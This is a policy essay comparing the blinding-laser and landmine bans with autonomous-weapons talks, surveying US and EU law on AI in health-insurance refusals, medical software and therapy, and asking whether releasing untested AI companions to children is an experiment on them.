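In October 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed specifically to cause permanent blindness. Armies were close to having them. A Chinese company was advertising one at arms fairs that year, and the United States was developing laser systems that could damage eyes. The Pentagon cancelled its main programme that October, and China later stopped production. Nobody has documented regular use of such weapons in any war since. Governments agreed on the ban before the weapons had spread, in the same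 consensus forum where talks on autonomous weapons have now stalled. General rules against unnecessary suffering already existed when they adopted it, which weakens the claim that a specific ban adds nothing to general law.

The ban on blinding lasers was easy to obey, though, because armies have many other ways to stop an enemy soldier. The protocol still permits lasers that dazzle temporarily, measure distances or disable optical equipment, even if they blind somebody by accident. Any country that cheated would have gained little. The ban was also clear because it depended on what a weapon was designed to do. In den Bosch's group defined autonomous weapons by what they can do, so the group cannot copy the laser protocol's wording.

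The 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines, which armies already used in huge numbers. About 165 countries joined, and members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The campaign's annual survey, *Landmine Monitor*, counted more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. Clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed to this fall, and newer wars have since pushed the number above 6,000 a year. Proven violations by members have been rare, but Yemen admitted in 2013 that its forces had laid mines two years earlier.

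Russia, which never joined the treaty, has mined large parts of Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, all citing the danger from Russia. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending its membership, but the treaty does not provide for suspension, and a member that withdraws during a war stays bound until the war ends. The five governments that left did so openly, with six months' notice, so the objection about cheating is partly mistaken. A better version of the objection still holds, because a ban comes under strain when a neighbour outside it is gaining an advantage and may invade.

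Autonomous weapons are closer to mines than to lasers in this respect. Drones depend on radio links, so a drone that can finish an attack alone is much more useful when the enemy jams them. Cheating would also be easier to hide. The same drone can run software that asks an operator for permission or software that doesn't, so an inspector couldn't tell which drones were autonomous by counting them. An army could accept the treaty in peacetime and install the autonomous software on the first day of a war.

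How much military capability a state would lose by complying depends on which weapons the treaty covers. The September text's definition excludes a drone that loses its link and flies on to a tank its operator has already chosen, so rules based on that definition would leave armies much of what they want against jamming. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would take away more. In Ukraine, drones attack individual soldiers, and a country short of troops would lose a way to hold its front line. Poland and Finland used the same reasoning when they left the mine treaty, and a government on Russia's border could be expected to do so again.

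The mine treaty is a precedent for getting round the consensus rule. After the CCW produced only modest limits on mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they had a treaty within fourteen months. Some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to do the same for autonomous weapons, according to Reuters. In September, Panama's delegate pointed to another option, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members have a conference called on a proposed protocol. But the CCW has always adopted its protocols by consensus, so opening negotiations this way could be easier than finishing them.

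Russia calls moving the talks out of the CCW counterproductive. South Africa, which supports negotiations, also warned against it because the CCW includes the military powers. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would bind mainly countries that do not have the most advanced weapons, though it could still influence governments that stay out. The United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but it is not known to have used them between the 1991 Gulf War and the end of 2024, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002. In November 2024, however, with Ukraine losing ground, it sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines.

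## The law on AI in medical care and health insurance

About a dozen American states require a human to make or review an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. Digital Health Insights (2026) counted nine states with laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026. The total is higher if it includes states such as Arizona, whose law protects patients in much the same way without mentioning AI.

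### How software enters a refusal

Most American insurers require prior authorization, or approval before treatment, for at least some procedures. The doctor's office sends billing codes and clinical notes, and software compares them with the insurer's criteria. If they meet the criteria, the insurer may approve the request at once. Otherwise a nurse usually reviews the file, and a doctor who works for the insurer may refuse the request. Lawyers call a refusal on medical grounds an adverse determination, a term that also includes delaying or reducing coverage. The patient can appeal to the insurer and then, with private insurance, to an independent reviewer.

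Insurers have used simple decision trees to review coverage requests for years. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes newer programs that learn from an insurer's past decisions and predict the outcome of a new request. A program trained this way can correctly predict the insurer's decision and still recommend refusing care that the patient needs. KFF cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, 84% of which used AI or machine learning for tasks that included prior authorization.

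### What the states require of the human

The state laws differ mainly in how much the human has to do. The table runs roughly from the weakest requirement to the strictest.

| Law | Date | What the law requires for a refusal | What an insurer might still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana HB 1271, on cutting a claim to a cheaper billing code | Passed March 2026 | A human employee or contractor reviews the medical record if AI is otherwise the sole basis | Use a reviewer with no medical training |
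| Nebraska LB 77; Iowa HF 2635 | In force January 2026; July 2026 | AI is not the sole basis, and a qualified clinician makes the refusal | Let the clinician adopt the AI's reasons |
| Georgia SB 444 | In force January 2027 | A clinical peer takes part in the review, and AI does not supersede that person's judgement | Count a brief look as taking part |
| Arizona HB 2175; Utah SB 319 | In force July 2026; January 2027 | The reviewer exercises independent medical judgement and does not rely solely on another source's recommendation | Show the reviewer the AI's answer first |
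| California SB 1120; Washington SB 5395 | In force January 2025; June 2026 | A licensed clinician decides after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her circumstances | Set a quota of cases per hour |
| Texas SB 815 | In force September 2025 | An automated system does not make the refusal, even partly | Use software for paperwork, and perhaps for advice |

Barring insurers from using AI as the "sole basis" for a refusal is a weak test, because an insurer passes it if anything besides the software contributes to the decision. Georgia's wording is better, but National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) notes that Georgia does not require insurers to tell patients or doctors that they use AI, which makes a breach hard to discover. Utah and Arizona require independent judgement, which comes closest to what a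 patient would want but which a regulator can't observe. A regulator can check how long a reviewer spent on the file, but none of the laws in the table sets a minimum time.

Texas has the strictest law as written. It bans insurers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", which could cover a program whose recommendation persuades the reviewer. But the law allows AI for administrative support, and insurers will argue that advice is support. Texas also lets its insurance commissioner inspect a system at any time. Washington requires insurers to report the share of their refusals that AI aided. Maryland's 2025 law, like California's, forbids AI itself to deny, delay or change care. According to Mondaq (2026), Alabama's law, passed in April 2026, gives AI a supplemental role and requires insurers to certify that they review their tools periodically.

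Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a human to sign off on the AI's decision. He also said that states cannot regulate "self-insured" plans, in which an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself. Most workers with insurance through their employer are in such plans, so the state laws do not protect them. Federal law entitles these workers to a "full and fair" review, but regulators have not explained what that means when software does some of the reviewing. Federal rules for private Medicare plans are clearer. An insurer may not judge medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores a patient's circumstances, and a health professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity.

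### The lawsuits and the appeals

Three large insurers face class actions over systems of this kind. The best known, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days because a program called nH Predict had determined that he no longer needed it, and that his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The program compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

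*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter hostile to the industry, cites internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the program. The documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, these employees had no real option to refuse to follow the program's predictions, whatever their formal authority.

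UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that doctors, not the program, make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract with them, since its policy documents promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit and says that a human is involved whenever it uses AI.

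The suit against Cigna alleges that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna answers that PxDx is a simple sorting tool for common, inexpensive tests, that it does not use AI, and that it cannot stop anyone from getting care because it applies only after patients have had the test. Refusing payment is different from refusing care, although the patient may still get the bill. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. If the allegation is true, licensed doctors signed all the refusals, so a law requiring only a doctor's signature would not have prevented them.

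Reports of the Lokken case often mention an "error rate" of 90%. The figure is the share of appealed refusals that UnitedHealth allegedly reversed, and the complaint says only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The two percentages don't show how many of the 100,000 refusals were wrong. The number could be about 90,000 if the patients who appealed were a representative sample, or a few hundred if only those with the clearest cases appealed.

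Figures for all private Medicare plans give a firmer minimum. In 2023 these plans refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and the plans reversed more than 80% of those. The reversals came to more than 300,000, or nearly one in ten of all refusals. Insurers reply that many reversals happen because doctors send in missing documents, which would make the first refusal a paperwork problem rather than a medical mistake, though a patient waiting for a nursing-home bed is delayed either way.

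These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, because insurers wrongly refused treatment long before they used it. They show that most patients who are refused treatment don't appeal, although appeals are their main safeguard, so a rule that protects patients only on appeal would help few of them.

### Medicare's pilot

Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance program for people over 65 and some disabled people, seldom required doctors to get approval in advance. In January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there must either request approval for 13 kinds of procedure, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds, or accept a review before Medicare pays. Six technology companies use AI to handle the requests.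 According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician must review every refusal, and the aim is "auto-approvals" wherever possible.

CMS had reasons to start the pilot. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) found that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and government auditors had reported fraud. But most of the increase came from higher prices, which prior authorization does not affect and which CMS cut separately. Most of the patients the pilot affects are seeking treatment for pain.

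The companies earn a percentage of the savings from requests they refuse. CMS does not pay for a refusal that a resubmission or appeal overturns, and it can expel a company that makes too many mistakes. It also reduces payments to companies with poor quality scores, but only by 5% to 10%, according to records obtained by EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for them. If a company with a perfect score earns $100 per refusal, a company with the worst score earns $90. The second company would make $2,250 from 25 refusals, while the first would make $2,000 from 20. Patients could remove this advantage by appealing, but figures from private Medicare plans suggest that few would.

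The program had problems at launch. According to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026), CMS wrote to the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days instead of the promised three. It also wrote to the Arizona contractor that the company had sent no decision letters. The companies blamed a rushed launch, and the New Jersey contractor said it had fixed most of the causes. EFF's records show that the Ohio contractor planned to approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

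*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, describes the case of Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman in Washington State with severe back pain. The contractor refused his steroid injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March after his doctor appealed. In between, he could not drive or leave the house. The report isn't neutral, since Cantwell is a Democrat who opposes the pilot and the hospitals in the accompanying survey dislike the extra work. But its figure of 15 to 20 days for a decision at the University of Washington's hospitals is consistent with the delays in CMS's own letters.

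Approval rates varied widely. In Texas the contractor approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review, according to figures from EFF's lawsuit that Healthcare Dive reported. Human reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first, which is good evidence that the review mattered. In Washington 47% of one contractor's decisions through 30 March were approvals, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*. Both contractors had to have a clinician review refusals. Differences in the requests may explain some of the gap, but the same formal safeguard does not guarantee the same result.

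A study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, doctors gave 15% fewer steroid injections than expected from the trend elsewhere, and used the other targeted services 19.5% less, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Services outside the pilot showed no significant change, which suggests that the new requirement caused the drop. According to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), the difference shrank after the first three months. Part of the early drop may therefore have been treatment that the backlog postponed. The researchers cannot tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, so neither side can yet call the result a success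 or a failure.

Congress has not stopped the pilot. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the notice launching the pilot was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress first. A House committee voted in June to cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary law that funds the pilot expires on 11 December.

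### Software that advises doctors and software that decides

No American regulator tests insurers' software before use, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines much of the software that doctors use. Under a 2016 law, a program that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device if it does not analyse medical images or signals and if the professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations, and so need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses scans or advises patients directly about treatment is generally not exempt. According to the FDA's guidance, someone treating an emergency may not have time to review the basis of a recommendation.

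The exemption assumes that doctors can find out how a program reached its answer, and another federal agency has made that harder. Under a final rule of 28 October 2026, makers of certified health-record software will no longer have to provide information about the sources behind their decision-support tools or follow specific risk-management rules for them (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026). The FDA also loosened its own guidance in January 2026, saying it would not enforce device rules against some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation.

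Software may make medical decisions without a doctor if the FDA authorises it. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina, taken at a primary care clinic, for diabetic eye disease. No doctor interprets the images. The program recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year. In its trial it detected about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease. A patient whose disease it misses may go a year without treatment. The FDA accepted that risk because the maker had measured it and because many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist.

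Utah has gone further by letting AI renew prescriptions. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement that allows the company Doctronic's AI to renew about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. The list leaves out opioid painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI may continue alone.

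If doctors found no dangerous renewal among the first 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 dangerous ones. The checks can catch a bad system, but they cannot establish that serious mistakes, such as missing a new drug interaction, are rare enough. On the other hand, people who run out of blood-pressure tablets and can't get an appointment also come to harm, and a doctor wrote the original prescription. Continuing to check a sample after the first 250 would cost little. A 2025 bill in Congress would let AI prescribe if the FDA authorised it and the state agreed, but Holland & Knight (2026) found in May that Congress had not yet passed any significant law on AI in healthcare.

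### Therapy, triage and the end of life

In August 2025, Illinois prohibited AI from providing psychotherapy. A licensed therapist there may use AI for scheduling and notes, and for some supporting work if the client consents. AI may not make therapeutic decisions, talk with clients in therapy or draw up a treatment plan that no professional has reviewed. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a similar law that year, while Utah regulates mental health chatbots through disclosure and privacy rules.

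The Illinois ban applies even to a chatbot proven safe and effective, which makes it one of the few true prohibitions in American medical law. A few months before the ban, researchers at Dartmouth published a trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot. Among 210 adults, those who used it for four weeks reported much larger improvements in depression than those on a waiting list. The comparison favours the chatbot, because people on the waiting list received no treatment and staff monitored the conversations. Evidence like this would count towards a licence, but it cannot exempt a chatbot from the Illinois ban.

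The law also leaves a large gap because it exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A general chatbot that desperate people confide in can probably operate as before, while a company cannot call its product therapy even if clinicians designed it to help such people. This gives companies a reason to describe their products as something other than therapy.

For triage, American law relies mostly on general duties. A 2024 federal rule requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from tools that support decisions about patients. The rule is relevant to a program whose mistakes fall on one group, such as patients who speak little English, but it does not require hospitals to prove a tool's accuracy before using it. American hospitals must also screen and stabilise anyone who arrives in an emergency, whatever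 a program recommends.

Laws on the end of life seldom mention AI, because they already name the people who decide. A patient can refuse treatment or leave instructions, and if she has left none, a relative or other representative speaks for her. Oregon's law on assisted dying requires two clinicians to confirm that the patient is terminally ill and choosing freely. Hospitals use software to predict who will die soon. In a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, such predictions, with reminders to doctors, raised the share of visits with high-risk patients in which doctors discussed end-of-life wishes from about 4% to about 15%. Philip Nitschke, who invented the Sarco suicide capsule, wants software to take over assessing whether a person has the mental capacity to choose to die, which would be illegal where the law requires a clinician's assessment.

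### The executive order against state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an order intended to limit state regulation of AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money, and directed officials to draft legislation that would override state AI laws. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and states' own purchases of AI, but not laws on insurance. The framework that the administration sent to Congress in 2026 would also keep general state laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud, according to KFF, so a state insurance law might survive if it counts as one of these.

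The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* points out that an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Only Congress or a court can, and a 1945 law makes it harder for Congress, because a federal statute generally does not override state insurance law unless it specifically relates to insurance. Legislators in Indiana, Utah and Alabama seem to have drawn the same conclusion, since all three states passed their laws on insurers' AI after the order, under Republican governors.

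The order has had more effect on general AI laws. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI discrimination law, which covered decisions about health care and insurance. In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in 2027. The state had already postponed the original law and was under pressure from businesses, so the lawsuit may only have sped up the change.

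### Europe

The European Union has had a general rule on automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 of its data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human reconsider. A decision that uses health data needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, so an insurer cannot rely on the contract alone.

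"Solely" creates the same loophole as "sole basis" in Iowa, but European courts have narrowed it. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, a company that sells a score for ranking claims could be making the decision, even if a clerk at the insurer signs the letter. Regulators also hold that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in ways that would make automated decisions easier to justify. Britain has already relaxed its version but kept strict limits on decisions that use health data.

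The AI Act adds duties for the makers of "high-risk" AI before sale, and for the hospitals or insurers that use it afterwards. AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device already needs an outside inspection, as most diagnostic software does. The Act also lists high-risk uses, including triage, insurance pricing and public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for healthcare. A private insurer's refusal of a single claim does not clearly fit any of these, so Article 22 of the GDPR may be the more important protection in Europe.

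Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, allow for human oversight, check the quality of their data and keep logs. People affected by a listed system will be able to ask for an explanation of its role in the decision. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for medical devices. After industry complained that the technical standards were not ready, EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to delay them until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Another Commission proposal would remove most of the Act's direct duties for medical devices, on the ground that device law already covers them. Until the duties start, a diagnostic program in Europe still has to pass inspection as a device, but hospital triage software that is not a device may face no AI-specific check.

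### Automated approvals

Most American laws on AI in health insurance restrict automated refusals but not automated approvals, and CMS designed WISeR the same way. The difference is justified because software that refuses a request overrides the recommendation of a doctor who has examined the patient, while software that approves it follows that recommendation. A patient who is wrongly refused may also lose her chance of recovery, whereas a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money.

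Reviewing approvals as well as refusals would also make each review less thorough. In the Texas figures, clinicians had to read 38 files out of every 100 requests. If they also had to read the 62 approvals, the same staff would have little more than a third as much time for each file. Oklahoma's House Bill 3675, still pending in July 2026, would require a qualified human to review every determination, which could make refusals less careful.

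Approvals can still do harm. Doctors earn money from the procedures they recommend, and an unnecessary injection or operation can cause bleeding or infection. Medical practices now also use AI to write their requests, and a program that learns which phrases pass will get weak requests approved along with good ones. Indiana's law addresses this by requiring a human to review claims that providers prepare with AI. Regulators could also have clinicians check a random sample of automatic approvals afterwards, which would catch abuse without making any patient wait.

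The justification depends on a doctor having made the original decision, so it doesn't cover every approval equally well. Utah's renewals are approvals too, but a doctor last considered the prescription months ago, and the patient's condition may have changed since. If a hospital asked to withdraw life support, approval by software would be more dangerous than refusal. The laws on refusals also do little about requests that nobody answers. Some, like Iowa's, mention delay, but only to bar AI from being the sole basis for a decision to delay. Edgerly would have been in as much pain if his file had sat in a queue.

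## Is children's use of untested AI an experiment on them?

A drug company has to get a review board's approval before it tries a new medicine on American 14-year-olds, but a company can offer them a chatbot that acts like a friend or a boyfriend without that approval. When Guterres and others call these children guinea pigs, they imply that the chatbot company is also running an experiment, without the usual safeguards.

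### Experiments, tests and releases

In an experiment, someone deliberately changes people's circumstances to learn from what happens to them. In a product test, a company tries a product on people who know they are testers, to fix faults or decide whether to sell it. In a release, the company offers the product to the public because it wants people to use it. It will learn something from their complaints and chat logs, but would release the product even if it learned nothing.

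By these definitions, releasing a chatbot is not usually an experiment, but that does not make the release more defensible. Researchers could find out whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier by giving it to half of a group and comparing them with the other half. When a company offers it to everyone, users run the same risk but nobody learns much, because teenagers who choose an AI companion probably differed from the rest to begin with.

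Companies run experiments on released products, often by giving different versions to randomly chosen users and keeping whichever holds people's attention longest. In January 2012 Facebook hid some of the cheerful or gloomy posts in the feeds of about 689,000 users to see whether those users' own posts would change. The results, published in 2014, caused an outcry because Facebook had not asked the users for permission. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, had decided that its research ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself. Facebook was already adjusting everybody's feed all the time, and far fewer people complained about that. Anyone who thinks the study was wrong needs to explain why changing the feeds without studying the effect was acceptable.

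### What American research law requires

The main rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). They define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and they apply when a federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates it. Unless a study is exempt, an institutional review board must approve it before it starts. The board must include someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone from outside the institution.

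Subpart D, published as *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017), adds rules for studies of children that the US health department conducts or funds. It sorts these studies into four categories.

| Category | Risk to the child | What else has to be true | Parents' permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | Minimal | Nothing further | One parent can be enough |
| 46.405 | More than minimal, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as with the alternatives | One parent can be enough |
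| 46.406 | Slightly more than minimal, with no direct benefit | The study is likely to yield vital knowledge about a disorder or condition the child has | Both parents, with exceptions |
| 46.407 | Anything else | The study could help with a serious problem affecting children, and the health secretary approves it after consulting experts and the public | Both parents, with exceptions |

Risk is minimal if it is no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in a routine examination. Children who are old enough must also assent, which means actively agreeing and not "mere failure to object". A board can waive assent if the study offers a child an important benefit that she can't get elsewhere. It can waive the parents' permission if asking them would not protect the child, as with some abused children, but it must then provide another protection.

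A company that releases a chatbot usually falls outside these rules because it has no federal research money and wants to sell a product, not to add to general knowledge. The FDA has similar rules that apply even without federal funding, but Marshall University's *What Constitutes Research* explains that they cover experiments with a "test article", meaning a drug, a medical device or something else the agency regulates. A companion chatbot that makes no medical claims ordinarily isn't one. The rules can be loose even where they apply. A university can study children's chat logs without anyone's consent if it records them in a way that does not identify the children.

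Some companies accept review voluntarily. OpenAI and MIT obtained a review board's approval and the participants' informed consent for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 adults. By contrast, *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) analysed a platform's real conversations with customers, some of them elderly, without a review board. The paper concedes that agreeing to terms of service is not informed consent to research.

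### A companion for 14-year-olds

Suppose a university with a federal health grant wants to give a companion chatbot to 300 ordinary 14-year-olds for six months. Its researchers might argue that the risk is minimal because talking to chatbots is already part of daily life at that age. If the ethics review board accepted that argument, companies could make almost any product count as minimal risk by releasing it widely before anyone studied it.

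The board would also have evidence against the claim. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 chatbots on simulated teenagers and found that the chatbots mishandled indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where they came up. Given that result, a board could approve a supervised half-hour conversation about hobbies as minimal risk, but it could hardly approve six months of private use at home on the same basis.

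The second category, 46.405, would suit a study of depressed or lonely teenagers if the researchers had good reason to expect the chatbot to help. The board would have to compare it with alternatives such as counselling. The benefit is harder to show for ordinary 14-year-olds, and 46.406 does not fit either because they have no disorder or condition for the study to investigate. That leaves 46.407, under which the health secretary would have to consult a panel of experts and invite public comment before the university could recruit anyone. A company could offer the same chatbot to millions of teenagers without asking a research board.

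Researchers might have too many rules, so this contrast alone does not show that companies have too few. But nearly everyone would agree that it should not be harder to start a careful study of 300 teenagers than to release an unstudied product to millions.

### Why a release might be wrong even if nobody is hurt

The argument that such a release wrongs children, whatever the law calls it, goes like this:

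1. Nobody knows how years of conversation with an AI companion affect a child's development.
2. A child cannot validly consent to a risk of that kind.
3. The company gains from exposing her to it, through revenue and through data that help it improve the product.
4. A researcher who exposed her on the same terms would need prior review, her parents' permission and her own agreement.
5. Selling the chatbot instead of studying it does not make the risk smaller or supply the missing consent.
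6. So a company that releases the chatbot untested wrongs her, even if she comes to no harm.

The fifth line is the most open to dispute. Research rules exist largely because scientists who want results may put them ahead of the people they study. A research subject often takes a risk for the benefit of strangers, whereas a customer uses a product for her own purposes and can stop. This difference is real, but it shrinks when the customer is 14 and the company earns more the longer she stays. So the fifth line is plausible for an AI companion designed to make her want to come back, but much less plausible for a program that checks her spelling.

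The conclusion depends on ignorance of the effects, so a company could answer it by learning enough about them beforehand. Pointing out that most of its users turned out fine would not answer it, because the conclusion does not depend on harm.

### Bicycles, parents and lost benefits

One objection is that every new product for children would then count as an experiment. Nobody ran a trial of comic books, and American safety law makes toymakers test for lead and choking hazards but not for effects on a child's friendships. The argument needs a limit, and its first premise could cover only products that could plausibly cause serious and lasting harm that past experience can't predict. This would exclude a new bicycle, which is much like earlier ones, but include an AI companion that remembers a child's secrets and answers at any hour, because it has no close precedent. Smartphones and social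 media would probably have met this test too, so anyone who accepts the limit must accept that society should have studied them before giving them to children.

Others hold that parents should decide, as they do when they let their children ski or play rugby without any official reviewing the choice. Under Subpart D, however, a parent's permission is never enough by itself to enroll a child in research, because a review board has to judge the risk first. Permission alone is also a weak safeguard with chatbots, since parents can't weigh a risk that nobody has measured and may not know that their child is talking to an AI companion. The case for parental choice is stronger once parents can read test results. The research rules are also stricter than those of ordinary life, and applying them to every product would take many reasonable decisions away from families.

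Delay also harms children. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* cites figures showing that 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in one year and that 40% of those, or about 7% of the age group, received no mental health care. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which pooled trials with adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced distress overall. The benefit was more reliable with chatbots that select replies from a prepared set than with generative ones, which compose new replies and which most teenagers now use. This is a good reason to test chatbots for depressed teenagers quickly, but it does not show that an untested companion would help them.

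Children also have rights to information and expression. In *General comment No. 25* (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the Convention, explained how the treaty applies to digital technology. Children the committee consulted in 28 countries had described that technology as vital to their lives. The committee wrote that any restriction on their expression online should be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that governments should not use safety filters to cut children off from information. It also accepted precautionary measures, particularly in the earliest years, and wanted governments to make companies publish assessments of their effects on children's rights.

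A ban on every untested chatbot would be hard to defend as proportionate, because a 15-year-old might use one to read about a war or about contraception. A ban on untested companions would restrict her much less, since she could get the same information from a chatbot that does not simulate affection. The committee also wrote that governments should ensure that automated systems do not influence children's emotions, and influencing emotions is roughly what companions do.

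### What happened with medicines

The most serious difficulty is that if companies are never allowed to try AI on children, nobody will find out which AI is safe for them. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI encountered this problem but did not resolve it. It opposed experimenting on children and also called for "extensive research" into how AI affects their social, cognitive and emotional development over time.

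Medicine has already faced a similar problem with drugs that were not tested in children. In the 1950s some newborn babies died after doctors gave them chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that their bodies could not break down. After a 1962 law required American drug labels to reflect what trials had proved, manufacturers began printing notices that they had not tested a medicine in children, according to *A New Ethical Challenge for Institutional Review Boards*. In 1968 the paediatrician Henry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans". Doctors still had to treat sick children, so they often chose the drug and the dose by their own judgement, as *Controlled Trials in Children* describes. Each treatment was in effect an experiment on one child, and nobody collected the results. Before 1997 more than 80% of approved drugs had no labelling information specific to children, according to the FDA.

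In 1997 Congress began giving companies six more months free of competition if they studied their drugs in children, and the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002 continued the reward. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 made studies compulsory for many new drugs, with no reward. More than 1,000 medicines have since gained information about children on their labels. Some of the new labels warn against giving the drug to certain children, according to FDA's *Pediatric Labeling Changes*. Enforcement has been weak, and ten years after a drug's approval only slightly more than half of the expected label changes have appeared.

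*Rational Use of Medicine in Children* criticises the policy, arguing that the early notices were mainly a defence against lawsuits and objecting to trials that treat everyone under an administrative age limit as physically immature. The second criticism is fair where a 16-year-old's body handles a drug much as an adult's does. It applies only partly to AI companions, whose risks concern friendship, romance and self-image, which are still changing at 16.

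An app whose terms of service exclude minors resembles a drug with one of the old notices. The company has protected itself, and children use the product anyway. These children are worse off than the patients of the 1960s in one respect, because no doctor decides whether they should use it.

The 2003 Act suggests how to deal with this. *Facilitating Expedited Drug Approval* explains that the Act covers drugs that children are likely to use and requires the company to submit its plan for studying the drug in children before the last stage of adult trials begins. A similar rule for chatbots would depend on who is likely to use them, so a company could not escape it by writing "adults only" in its terms. The reward in the 2002 Act would be harder to copy, because chatbot companies do not depend on patents the way drug companies do.

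### Testing in stages

A company can learn a lot about its product by testing it on simulated children before any real child uses it. Twelve clinicians helped Mock and colleagues design simulated teenagers and wrote 106 situations. The researchers expanded these into 983 versions in which the teenager behaved differently, for example by refusing help or pressing the chatbot to change its answer. An AI model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations, and another graded the chatbots against 22 safety criteria.

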